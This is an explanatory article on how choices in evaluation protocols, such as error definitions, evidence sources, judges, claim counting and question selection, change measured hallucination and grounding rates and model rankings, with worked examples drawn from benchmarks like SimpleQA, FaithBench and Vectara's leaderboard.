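# How evaluation methods change measured hallucination and grounding rates in language models

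## What a hallucination rate measures and how one is produced

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It sometimes produces text that is fluent and confident but wrong, which researchers call a hallucination. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's output that an evaluator marks as hallucinated, such as 4% of its answers or 12% of the statements in them. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and buyers consult them before using a model for medical notes or legal research.

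To produce a hallucination rate, evaluators decide what counts as an error, choose questions, collect the model's answers and grade them. A different decision at any of these steps can change the rate for the same model. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) found a several-fold difference between two sets of grading instructions on notes from the same medical consultations.

### What the word covers

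OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the everyday definition of hallucinations as plausible but false statements. An older definition, from research on automatic summaries, counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document, even if the added information is correct (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, 2020).

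Factuality is whether a claim is true. Faithfulness, also known as grounding, is whether the source the model was using supports the claim. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a news article that misprints the title of a Taylor Swift album as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, while one that corrects it to "1989" is true but unfaithful. A claim that the chosen evidence does not support may therefore still be true.

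*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) judges hallucination against the model's input and training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although its answer is out of date. Because researchers do not agree on a definition, a reader must know which one the evaluator used to interpret a hallucination rate.

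A claim is a short statement that someone can check on its own. The judge decides whether a piece of output is hallucinated, and can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or, often, another language model. An abstention is a response in which the model says it does not know or cannot answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) lists several grounds for abstaining: the question may have no answer, the model's confidence may be too low, or an answer may conflict with human values. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering from documents that a search step fetches and places in the model's input. Faithfulness matters a great deal in RAG because the user expects the documents to support the answer.

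### From question to rate

The protocol is the full set of choices that turns a model's outputs into a rate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) uses the term similarly, for all the procedures of an evaluation from selecting test items to scoring outputs. To see the choices in order, suppose a company has built an assistant that answers tourists' questions about Paris from guidebook pages, and wants to know how often it hallucinates.

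The evaluator must first define an error by deciding whether a claim fails because it is false or because the guidebook page does not contain it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend borrowing from the social sciences and separating arguments about what a concept means from arguments about how to measure it. Two evaluators can agree on how to grade answers and still disagree on what a hallucination is.

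The next step is to choose the questions. The model will probably have little trouble with famous monuments and more trouble with obscure chapels. A question about a monument that never existed tests whether the model abstains.

The running conditions are the circumstances in which the model answers. They include its instructions, whether it can search the web, how much it reasons before answering, and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. They also include which company hosts the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

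After collecting the answers, the evaluator chooses whether to count hallucinations by response or by claim. Counting by claim requires claim decomposition, splitting each answer into short statements and checking them one by one. This is difficult, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) lists responses with several vague claims among the things that make hallucination hard to define and measure. If a claim is left out during decomposition, the judge never checks it.

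Next the evaluator supplies the evidence for checking each unit, which might be the guidebook page, an encyclopedia or the open web. If two pieces of evidence disagree, the protocol needs a rule for which one takes precedence, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) calls a conflict policy. In the Taylor Swift example, this policy determines whether "1988" or "1989" is the error.

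The judge then compares each unit with the evidence. If the judge is a language model, it follows a judge prompt, the written instructions on what to flag and how to treat doubtful cases. If the page gives a tower's height as 330 metres and the assistant answers "over 300 metres", the prompt may determine whether the judge flags the answer.

Last comes the scoring rule, which turns the verdicts into a fraction:

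hallucination rate = units flagged as hallucinated ÷ units counted

The numerator of a hallucination rate depends on the error definition, the evidence, the judge and the judge prompt. The denominator depends on the unit being counted and on whether abstentions and undecided cases are included. A 5% rate reported without these details could mean 5% of claims, 5% of responses, or 5% of the questions the model attempted. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft auditing tool that ties every rate to a written specification of these choices, so a reader who finds two conflicting rates can look up where the procedures differed.

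### One answer, three rates

Suppose a tourist asks about the Eiffel Tower. The guidebook page correctly gives its location, builder and year of completion, and nothing else. The assistant replies: "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars. Gustave Eiffel's company built it and completed it in 1889. It is made of wrought iron, and it was the tallest structure in the world until 1950." The date 1950 is wrong, because the Chrysler Building in New York surpassed the tower in 1930.

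| Claim | On the page? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It stands on the Champ de Mars | Yes | Yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | Yes | Yes |
| The company completed it in 1889 | Yes | Yes |
| It is made of wrought iron | No | Yes |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1950 | No | No |

An evaluator who counts claims and checks factuality finds one failure in five, a rate of 20%. Checking the same claims for faithfulness gives two failures in five, or 40%, because the page supports neither the wrought iron nor the record. If a single failed claim makes the whole response a hallucination, as in Liu and colleagues' formal definition, an evaluator who counts responses finds one hallucination in one response, or 100%. The rate could even be 0% if the evaluator used the page as the only evidence and flagged only claims that it contradicts, because the page mentions neither the material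 nor the record.

A rate of 100% seems absurd for a mostly correct answer, partly because the sample contains only one answer. Adding nine flawless answers of five claims each lowers the rate by response to 10% and the rates by claim to 2% for factuality and 4% for faithfulness. The highest of the three rates is still five times the lowest.

These figures are all graded and calculated correctly, but they suit different purposes. A tourist mostly wants true answers, so the remark about wrought iron does no harm. A hospital that needs to trace every line of a summary to the patient's record would want the judge to flag such an addition, true or not. Someone deciding whether to check each answer before using it needs the rate by response, which is the share of answers that contain any error.

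### Level, gap and order

People often use hallucination rates to choose between models, so it matters whether a change of protocol alters the level of the rates, the gap between two models, or their order. If two models change order when only the protocol has changed, this is a ranking reversal. The invented figures below illustrate one protocol and four changes to it.

| Change of protocol | Model A | Model B | Gap (B minus A) |
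|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Adds 6 points to both | 16% | 20% | 4 points |
| Halves both rates | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Adds 2 points to A and 8 to B | 12% | 22% | 10 points |
| Adds 9 points to A and 2 to B | 19% | 16% | −3 points |

If the new protocol moves A's rate by *a* points and B's by *b* points, the new gap (B's rate minus A's) equals the old gap plus (*b* − *a*). When *a* and *b* are equal, the gap and the ranking stay the same. Halving both rates shrinks the gap but keeps the order, because multiplying two numbers by the same positive factor leaves the larger one larger. The order reverses only when *a* exceeds *b* by more than the old gap. This happens in the last row, where 9 exceeds 2 by 7 points and the old gap was 4.

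The shifts are unequal because models write differently. Suppose that 10 of every 100 claims from model A and 14 of every 100 from model B are false, and that none of these false claims appear in the source. Model A often adds background, so another 9 of its claims are true but absent from the source. Model B stays closer to its documents and adds only 2 such claims. Model A then has the lower error rate on factuality, 10% against 14%, but model B has the lower rate on faithfulness, 16% against 19%. These are the first and last rows of the table, and only the error definition differs between them.

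The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to grade all the models in a comparison with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. This is sound advice, since a difference between models may otherwise come from the graders. But even when models share a protocol, changing it can shift their results by different amounts. In the example, both models went through the same protocol each time, and the switch to faithfulness still worsened A's result much more than B's. Fogliato and colleagues therefore propose repeating the comparison under other reasonable protocols and putting more trust in a difference that is large relative to the shifts those protocols cause.

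An equal shift in every model's rate does not change their ranking, but it can still affect other decisions. A buyer who rejects any model above 15% would accept model A under the original protocol but reject it under the one that adds 6 points to both models.

### Noise and real change

Measured rates also vary when the protocol stays the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of this random variation. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers when asked the same question again. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it, partly because of how providers batch requests. Data noise arises because the evaluator could have drawn a different, equally good set of questions. Rerunning the test on the same questions reveals prediction noise, and averaging over the reruns reduces it. Data noise doesn't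 show up in these reruns, and reducing it requires more questions.

If a model hallucinates on 10% of questions and is tested once on each of 500, the standard error of the measured rate, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. A result of 9% or 11% would be unremarkable. Using a language model as the judge adds some variation, so Fogliato and colleagues grade the same transcripts several times and also generate new ones. They treat the spread of the resulting rates as a noise floor and disregard smaller changes.

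Averaging over more questions does not remove protocol dependence. Ten thousand questions graded by a strict judge give a very precise estimate of the model's rate under that judge, but they do not bring the estimate any closer to the rate under a lenient one.

That leaves real change in the model, which an evaluator can separate from a change of protocol by keeping the old answers. Imagine that a developer reports 8% in March and 12% for a new version in June, having replaced the judge in between. Grading both sets of answers with both judges might give this:

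| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 8% | 13% |
| June answers | 7% | 12% |

The model improved by 1 point, which may be no more than noise, but the published figures make it look 4 points worse because the new judge raised both versions' measured rates by 5 points. If the new judge had given the June answers 15%, the new version would have looked better under one judge and worse under the other, and the evaluator would have had to decide which judge to believe before saying which version hallucinates less.

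Stored answers are enough if only the judge, the judge prompt, the evidence or the scoring rule has changed. If the questions or the running conditions have changed, the evaluator has to run the old version again, and by then the developer may have withdrawn it.

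## Deciding what counts as unsupported, and against which evidence

In the Eiffel Tower example, the wrought iron was a true detail missing from the guidebook page. Evaluators disagree about whether such a detail is an error, and they can choose from at least six definitions of an error. Each definition requires its own kind of evidence, and gaps or mistakes in that evidence also change the measured hallucination rate.

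### Six definitions of an error

An evaluator can count a claim as an error simply because it is false. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which has 4,326 short factual questions, each with one reference answer. Graders treat the reference answer as the truth, regardless of where the model found its own answer.

Evaluators of summaries and RAG systems more often check whether the source supports the claim. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard for which the company Vectara asks each model for summaries strictly grounded in a passage and reports the share that contain hallucinations. A narrower definition of hallucination covers only claims that the source contradicts. *RT4CHART* (Yu, 2026) separates contradiction from lack of support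 by labelling each claim as entailed (the retrieved text supports it), contradicted or baseless.

Some evaluations count a claim as a hallucination only if neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer supports it. *RAGChecker* (2024), a set of metrics for RAG systems, uses this definition, as does LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Hallucination*, the documentation for a commercial test.

A model that has to cite its sources can make two more errors. It may cite a work that does not exist, or cite a real work for something the work does not contain. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks for both and counts a claim as hallucinated if either check fails. One example is a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim cited the right paper with the right details, but SimpleQA's makers deliberately chose answers that should not change over time.

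| Error definition | Example from the Paris assistant | Where evaluators use it |
|---|---|---|
| False | The tower was the tallest structure until 1950 | SimpleQA |
| Absent from the source | The tower is wrought iron, when the page gives no material | Vectara's leaderboard |
| Contradicted by the source | The company finished it in 1887, when the page gives 1889 | Yu's "contradicted" label |
| Both absent and false | The 1950 claim, when the page does not mention the record | *RAGChecker*, LatticeFlow AI |
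| Citation real but not supporting the claim | A height cited to a real book that gives no height | Fan and colleagues' content check |
| Citation invented | A height cited to a book that nobody wrote | Fan and colleagues' reference check |

A category can include more errors than its name suggests. The reference check in Fan and colleagues' benchmark fails any citation whose details do not match the record exactly. Their judge rejected a citation of a real physics article because the model gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, though a human annotator accepted it. The rate of failed references is therefore somewhat higher than the rate of invented works.

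### How the definitions overlap

*RAGChecker* includes formulas that show how several of these rates fit together. Each claim in an answer goes through two tests: whether any retrieved passage supports it, and whether the reference answer supports it. Suppose 100 claims from a RAG system come out like this:

| | Reference answer supports the claim | Reference answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages support the claim** | 70 | 6 |
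| **Passages do not** | 15 | 9 |

An evaluator who checks faithfulness alone counts 15 + 9 claims, a rate of 24%. An evaluator who checks only against the reference answer counts 6 + 9, or 15%. The rate of claims that fail both tests is 9%. *RAGChecker* calls the 15 claims self-knowledge, because the model presumably knew them from training, and the 6 claims noise sensitivity, because the model repeated something wrong from its documents. For any system,

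1 − faithfulness = self-knowledge + hallucination

so a model that often adds correct background can have poor faithfulness and a low hallucination rate at the same time.

The definition that requires both faults leaves out the 6 claims copied from bad documents, which LatticeFlow AI classes as attribution errors. A system with a badly outdated knowledge base could therefore score 0% and still mislead its users regularly. The definition also treats a claim as correct only if the reference answer supports it, so it can count true statements as hallucinations. For example, if the reference answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower's completion is only "1889", a true remark about wrought iron counts as incorrect, and it becomes a hallucination if the retrieved pages don't mention the material either.

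### The same summaries under three counts

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how changing the definition of unfaithfulness affects a comparison of models on the same summaries. Human annotators marked the unfaithful parts of the summaries and sorted them under three labels.

- **Unwanted** means a clear hallucination that a reader would not welcome. It may contradict the passage, or it may be something that the passage does not support and that is not factual either. If the passage reports that penguins cannot fly, "No birds can fly" is Unwanted.
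- **Benign** means that the passage clearly does not contain the statement, but that world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it. If the passage gives the price of Tesla's Model S, "Model S is made by Tesla" is Benign.
- **Questionable** means that people may disagree on whether it is a hallucination at all, as when a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours".

The summaries came from Vectara's leaderboard. To avoid labelling obvious cases, Bao and colleagues ran five automatic detectors and kept only the passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten models' summaries. They then removed noisy passages and ones that needed specialist knowledge of sport, which left 75 passages with ten summaries each. At least two of eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, labelled each summary, first alone and then after discussing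 their disagreements.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement between their specialist annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Alpha was as low as 0 in some of the independent rounds, and discussion raised it considerably. After discussion, it was 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from Unwanted ones. Adding a borderline category lowered it to 0.679 when that category was Benign, and to 0.582 when it was Questionable and Benign counted as consistent.

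Each summary's label is the worst one that anyone gave to any part of it. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated, with the model's rank in brackets, as the definition of hallucinated widens from the Unwanted label alone to all three labels.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus Questionable | Plus Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
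| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% (5) | 66.7% (6) | 77.3% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% (7) | 74.7% (7) | 80.0% (6) |
| Command R | 68.0% (8) | 84.0% (10) | 92.0% (10) |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% (9) | 77.3% (8) | 84.0% (8) |
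| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% (10) | 78.7% (9) | 85.3% (9) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from joint third to seventh when all three labels count as errors, mainly because 21% of its summaries had nothing worse than a Benign addition. That share was 5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which climbs from sixth to fourth. Claude is 8 points better than Gemini if only Unwanted summaries count and 13 points worse if all three labels do, so the error definition alone reverses their order.

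With only 75 summaries per model, many of these ranks could change if a few summaries were labeled differently. Claude leads Gemini on Unwanted summaries by six, and GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by three. The unequal shift is harder to attribute to chance, since including the two milder labels adds 26 summaries to Claude's count and 10 to Gemini's.

The rates are also much higher than ordinary use would produce, because the selection kept only difficult passages. The best automatic detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62% on them, compared with 50% for guessing. The selection also used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as detectors, so the choice of passages depended partly on the models being compared.

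The rule for combining annotators' labels is also part of the definition. Tamber and colleagues reused the annotations but gave each summary the worst label that a majority of annotators supported. By their counts, 396 of the 750 summaries (53%) are Unwanted. Under the original rule, which lets a single annotator's label make a summary Unwanted, the average across the ten models is 57%.

### Encyclopedia, search results or full text

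In these summaries the evidence is a single short passage, but evaluators of open questions have to choose what evidence to use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of what models can recall without searching, which uses only questions whose answers Wikipedia explicitly supports. The rationale is that a model has very likely seen Wikipedia in training, so a wrong answer reflects poor recall rather than a lack of exposure. The test is also limited to facts that do not change or that the question ties to a date.

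A single encyclopedia works well as evidence when the evaluators have fitted the questions to it. It works less well for long answers, where a model can bring up anything. Fan and colleagues raise this objection to Bang and colleagues' benchmark, which uses Wikipedia articles to stand in for the training data. A model may have learned something from another source, so an answer that conflicts with the article may still agree with what the model learned.

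The open web covers more, but an automatic checker may read very little of each page. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, splits a response into claims, as FActScore and other claim-by-claim checkers do, and runs five searches for each one. It reads only the snippets that the search engine returns, so it may mark a true claim as unsupported if the support is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. In one case from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a physics review for the effect of hypothetical particles called leptoquarks on a rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms, but a judge with the full text found the supporting passage.

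To measure the difference, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check the roughly 120 claims in ten responses about research papers. The table shows how often each automatic judge matched the labels the postgraduates settled on.

| Comparison | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Full-text judge with both people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
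| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, snippets only | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Reading full texts helps most, as expected, in judging whether the source supports the claim. The gain over SAFE is 6 points, or about seven claims, which is weak evidence. Missing context explains only half of the cases that SAFE got wrong and the full-text judge got right. In the other half, the judges differed on how closely a claim has to match the source's wording. The full-text judge also works from extracts, because it downloads whole pages and PDFs but uses only the most relevant 1,500 words or so.

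### Failed references and failed content

Fan and colleagues built this judge for a benchmark of 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The instructions require an in-text citation for every factual claim. After the first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three non-coding domains and sampled up to five claims per response. They graded each coding answer as a whole, checking for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist.

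They tested two late-2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, with and without web search. Searching cut Claude's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT's from 53.8% to 38.2%, so Claude had the higher rate without search and the lower rate with it. The effect varied by subject. Claude's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines but rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding, and GPT's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal cases.

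For research questions, the published figures let readers separate hallucinated claims by type of error. Subtracting the failed references from the total leaves the claims that cite a real work that does not support them.

| Model, research questions | All hallucinated claims | Reference failed | Reference real, content unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
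| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

With web search, the two models look nearly equal if an evaluator counts only failed references (6.4% and 7.0%), but Claude does 23 points better if the evaluator also checks the content. Among claims with a real reference, web search reduced the share with unsupported content from 66% to 49% for GPT and from 74% to 24% for Claude. GPT's unsupported content still stayed near 47% of all claims, because web search removed most of its failed references and left many more real citations that could fail on content.

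Part of the gap between the models may come from the sources they cited. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers, many of them PDFs the models could not open. A model that cites easier sources will have fewer content failures even if it is no more careful.

Rates also rose from turn to turn in the three domains with citations, and the researchers suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. In coding, rates fell over the conversation, apparently because users moved from broad requests to narrow fixes. Testing only first answers would therefore understate the rate for a legal assistant and overstate it for a coding one.

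### Claims that nobody can verify

A judge cannot check some claims because a page is behind a paywall, a link is dead or the search finds no evidence either way. An evaluator can leave these claims out of the count, treat them as supported or treat them as hallucinated. Suppose two models make 100 claims each. Model A has 30 unsupported claims, 60 supported and 10 that cannot be checked. Model B has 25 unsupported, 45 supported and 30 that cannot be checked.

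| Treatment of claims that the judge cannot check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 33% (30 of 90) | 36% (25 of 70) |
| Treat them as sound | 30% | 25% |
| Treat them as hallucinated | 40% | 55% |

Model B looks better only if the evaluation counts unverifiable claims as supported. Because this choice can change the comparison even when the models stay the same, a report should give the number of unverifiable claims beside each model's rate. If that number is large and differs between models, it may matter more than the gap between their rates.

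Fan and colleagues count only "extracted and verifiable" claims in the denominator, which excludes the rest. Under their instructions, the judge does not flag a claim if a site blocks access or times out. If the judge can reach the web but cannot find the cited work, or cannot tell which work the citation means, the claim counts as a hallucination. This second rule suits a benchmark about citations, because a reader could not follow such a reference either. However, it also means that a correct citation can count as a hallucination because the judge searched poorly. For example, the judge failed a correct citation of a US appeals court case because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers in the records it found.

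The step that extracts claims can also drop some before they are judged, because it keeps only those with both a citation and a statement that the citation is supposed to support. If a model ignores the instruction to cite and asserts something false with no reference, that claim counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Access to evidence can affect which models appear in a table. The researchers left out Gemini with web search because their judge could not open the links it returned.

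### When the evidence log is incomplete

For a RAG system, the relevant evidence is whatever the model read before it answered, so the evaluator depends on a record of what was read. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe how a faulty record hid a large effect. Their software lets a research group ask questions about its own collection of papers. On 199 biology questions, they compared placing five retrieved documents in the model's input with letting the model search and read repeatedly before it answered. A small classifier then measured the share of each answer's claims that the retrieved passages supported.

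At first the two methods looked equally faithful, with supported shares that differed by only 0.010 to 0.023 across two models and three runs. This was because the program that saved the evidence used an outdated list of retrieval tools. The list omitted two newer stages of the repeated search, so the judge never received many of the passages that the model had read. With a complete record, the average supported share was as follows:

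| Model | Five documents | Repeated search | Difference on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.290 | 0.627 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.282 | 0.540 | 0.258 |

Replication was falsely reassuring because every run used the same list. The omission also lowered only one method's score, and a measurement defect of this kind can erase a real gap between methods. An evaluator is more likely to catch it by checking some of the claims the judge rejected against the model's full input.

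The corrected figures can still understate faithfulness, because the judge compares each claim with one passage at a time and doesn't count support spread over several. For example, if one guidebook page dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and another dates the Gare d'Orsay railway station to 1900, the two pages together support the claim that the tower is eleven years older, but neither does alone. Fischer and colleagues therefore treat all their faithfulness figures as lower bounds. An appendix to their paper says that claims are checked against the union of all passages, which is consistent with the main text only if the judge checks those passages one by one.

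A judge given all the passages at once could combine them, but it would also have much more text in which to overlook something. The number of passages also matters. Repeated search produced 26 to 38 passages per answer, compared with five abstracts for the simpler method. Fischer and colleagues consider the comparison fair because they score each method against its own evidence, but a judge with 30 passages has more chances to find one that seems to match a claim, which could explain some of the gain.

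### Errors in the reference answers

A reference answer is a piece of evidence too, and it can be wrong. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, a share *e* of the reference answers are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The grader then fails the model whenever a right answer meets a wrong reference, and the measured error rate is about

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *e*

If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, which is roughly the error rate that SimpleQA's makers estimated for their benchmark, a model that errs on 50% of questions has a measured error rate of 51.5%. A model that errs on 2% has a measured rate of 4.9%, more than double its true rate. Mistakes in the answer key hardly affect the measured rate for weak models, but they can account for most of the measured errors of a very good model. Fan and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-5 with web search,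 whose accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA is already close to the ceiling.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, repaired the SimpleQA benchmark in steps and rescored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each one. They used F1, the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower value) of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini attempted almost every question, so its F1 is nearly the same as its accuracy.

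| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source document, drop near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
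| Drop questions that leading models all answer correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Removing such redundancy barely changed the score, but fixing the reference answers raised it by 4.4 points. For non-numerical questions, Haas and colleagues corrected the answers where they could and removed questions that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer. For numerical questions, they removed any where a source differed from the reference answer by more than 5%.

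The acceptable ranges are the cleanest test because the questions stayed the same and only the definition of a correct answer changed. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was 8,282, and the original grader marked a response of 8,333 wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Changes like this added 1.9 points, equivalent to about 20 more correct answers out of 1,073.

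The last step reversed most of the gain. To keep the benchmark difficult, the researchers dropped questions that three leading models had all answered correctly. Gemini finished half a point above its original score, though the rise and the later fall were each much larger than that.

Among other models, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 points between the two versions, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4 and GPT-4o lost 3.5, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. As a result, DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4, although the same judge graded both versions. The choice of questions, rather than better reference answers, could explain some of these changes. At several steps the researchers favoured questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had got wrong. This would tend to lower GPT-4o's score, and perhaps those of the later Claude models if they tend to miss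 the same questions as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Errors in human labels can also make hallucination look rarer than it is. When Yu had people re-annotate existing benchmark answers, they found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels recorded. A detector that correctly flagged the newly found cases would have lost points for false alarms under the old labels.

### Source-only grading or credit for true additions

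Grading strictly against the source makes the most sense when the source is the authority. Nobody can check a summary of a patient's consultation or an unpublished contract against an encyclopedia, and a plausible addition may be wrong for that patient or contract. Even a true addition shows that the model went outside its documents, and the next one may be false. Strict grading is also simpler because the judge only has to decide whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

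Fan and colleagues object that source-only grading partly measures whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the supplied text. A model that ignores the instruction but adds only true information will score badly even though it isn't prone to making things up. This is a good reason not to read a faithfulness rate as a model's general tendency to hallucinate. The objection carries less weight for a company choosing a model for a RAG product, because the company needs the model to stay within the documents.

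LatticeFlow AI argues for forgiving true additions because a correct claim from the model's own knowledge can still help the user, whereas an unsupported claim that is also wrong misleads. Bao and colleagues likewise note that users often value what a model adds through reasoning and factual knowledge. Strict graders have to count even some very mild additions as hallucinations, such as a summary that says "Joe Biden" when the passage mentions only "President Biden".

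The same example shows a drawback of forgiving additions that are true but unsupported. Bao and colleagues labelled it Benign because they assumed that most people in the world know the first name of the current US president, so the label depends on who is reading and when. Someone has to decide which additions are true and which are common knowledge, and the fall in agreement on borderline labels suggests that people do this less reliably than they spot clear errors. An automatic judge needs either a very full reference answer or the ability to search, which brings back the problems of snippets, dead links and faulty answer keys.

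Strict grading suits medical notes, legal documents, private records and any product advertised as answering from a given set of files. Allowing true additions suits the tourist assistant, a tutor or a general search tool. Evaluators who label each claim for both support and truth can serve both uses with one set of labels. In the example of 100 claims, they would report 15% true additions, 9% unsupported errors and 6% errors that the system copied from incorrect documents.

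## Choosing the test questions and the conditions in which the model runs

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions, even when the definition of an error stays the same. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports that BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, hallucinated on 61.4% of the questions in MedMCQA and 57.4% of those in MedQA, which both contain multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The rate was 4.5% on PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about research abstracts. An average over all these questions would depend mostly on how many came from each set.

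Choosing hard cases can raise a rate even more. In August 2025, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Bao and colleagues picked hard passages from the same leaderboard, and human annotators found clear hallucinations in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries of them. The ranking of models also changed. Qwen2.5 7B beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the leaderboard, with 2.8% against 4.6%, but had the worst rate of all ten models on the selected passages. Some of these differences may come from using human annotators instead of the leaderboard's automatic detector.

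### A leaderboard before and after its relaunch

Vectara uses HHEM, a classifier it built, to score the summaries on its leaderboard from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

In November 2025, Vectara replaced its short news articles with a larger and harder collection because the best models had nearly the same scores. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, or roughly 24,000 words. The table compares the rates before and after the change. For several models, Vectara's announcement gives the new rate only as above 10%.

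| Model | Old board, August 2025 | New board, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for the May 2025 version | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not yet released | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rate rose by 0.4 points and gpt-oss-120b's by more than 7, which reversed their order. The old gap between them was half a point, or about four summaries, so the old leaderboard gave little reason to prefer either model. The new gap is far too large to be due to chance.

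Vectara attributes the higher rates to the harder articles, but several other parts of the protocol changed as well.

| Part of the protocol | Old board | New board |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 short documents, mostly news | Over 7,700, in ten subjects including law and medicine |
| Instructions to the model | Summarize concisely, using only the passage | Also: do not infer, stay under 20% of the original length, use a set sentence to decline |
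| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 by May 2026 |
| Summaries counted | The 831 documents that every model summarized | Every article that the model in question summarized |

Vectara's announcement does not give the detector's version. The newer version number comes from *hallucination-leaderboard*, a description of the project by the software agency DEV.co, so the detector may have changed at the relaunch or some months later.

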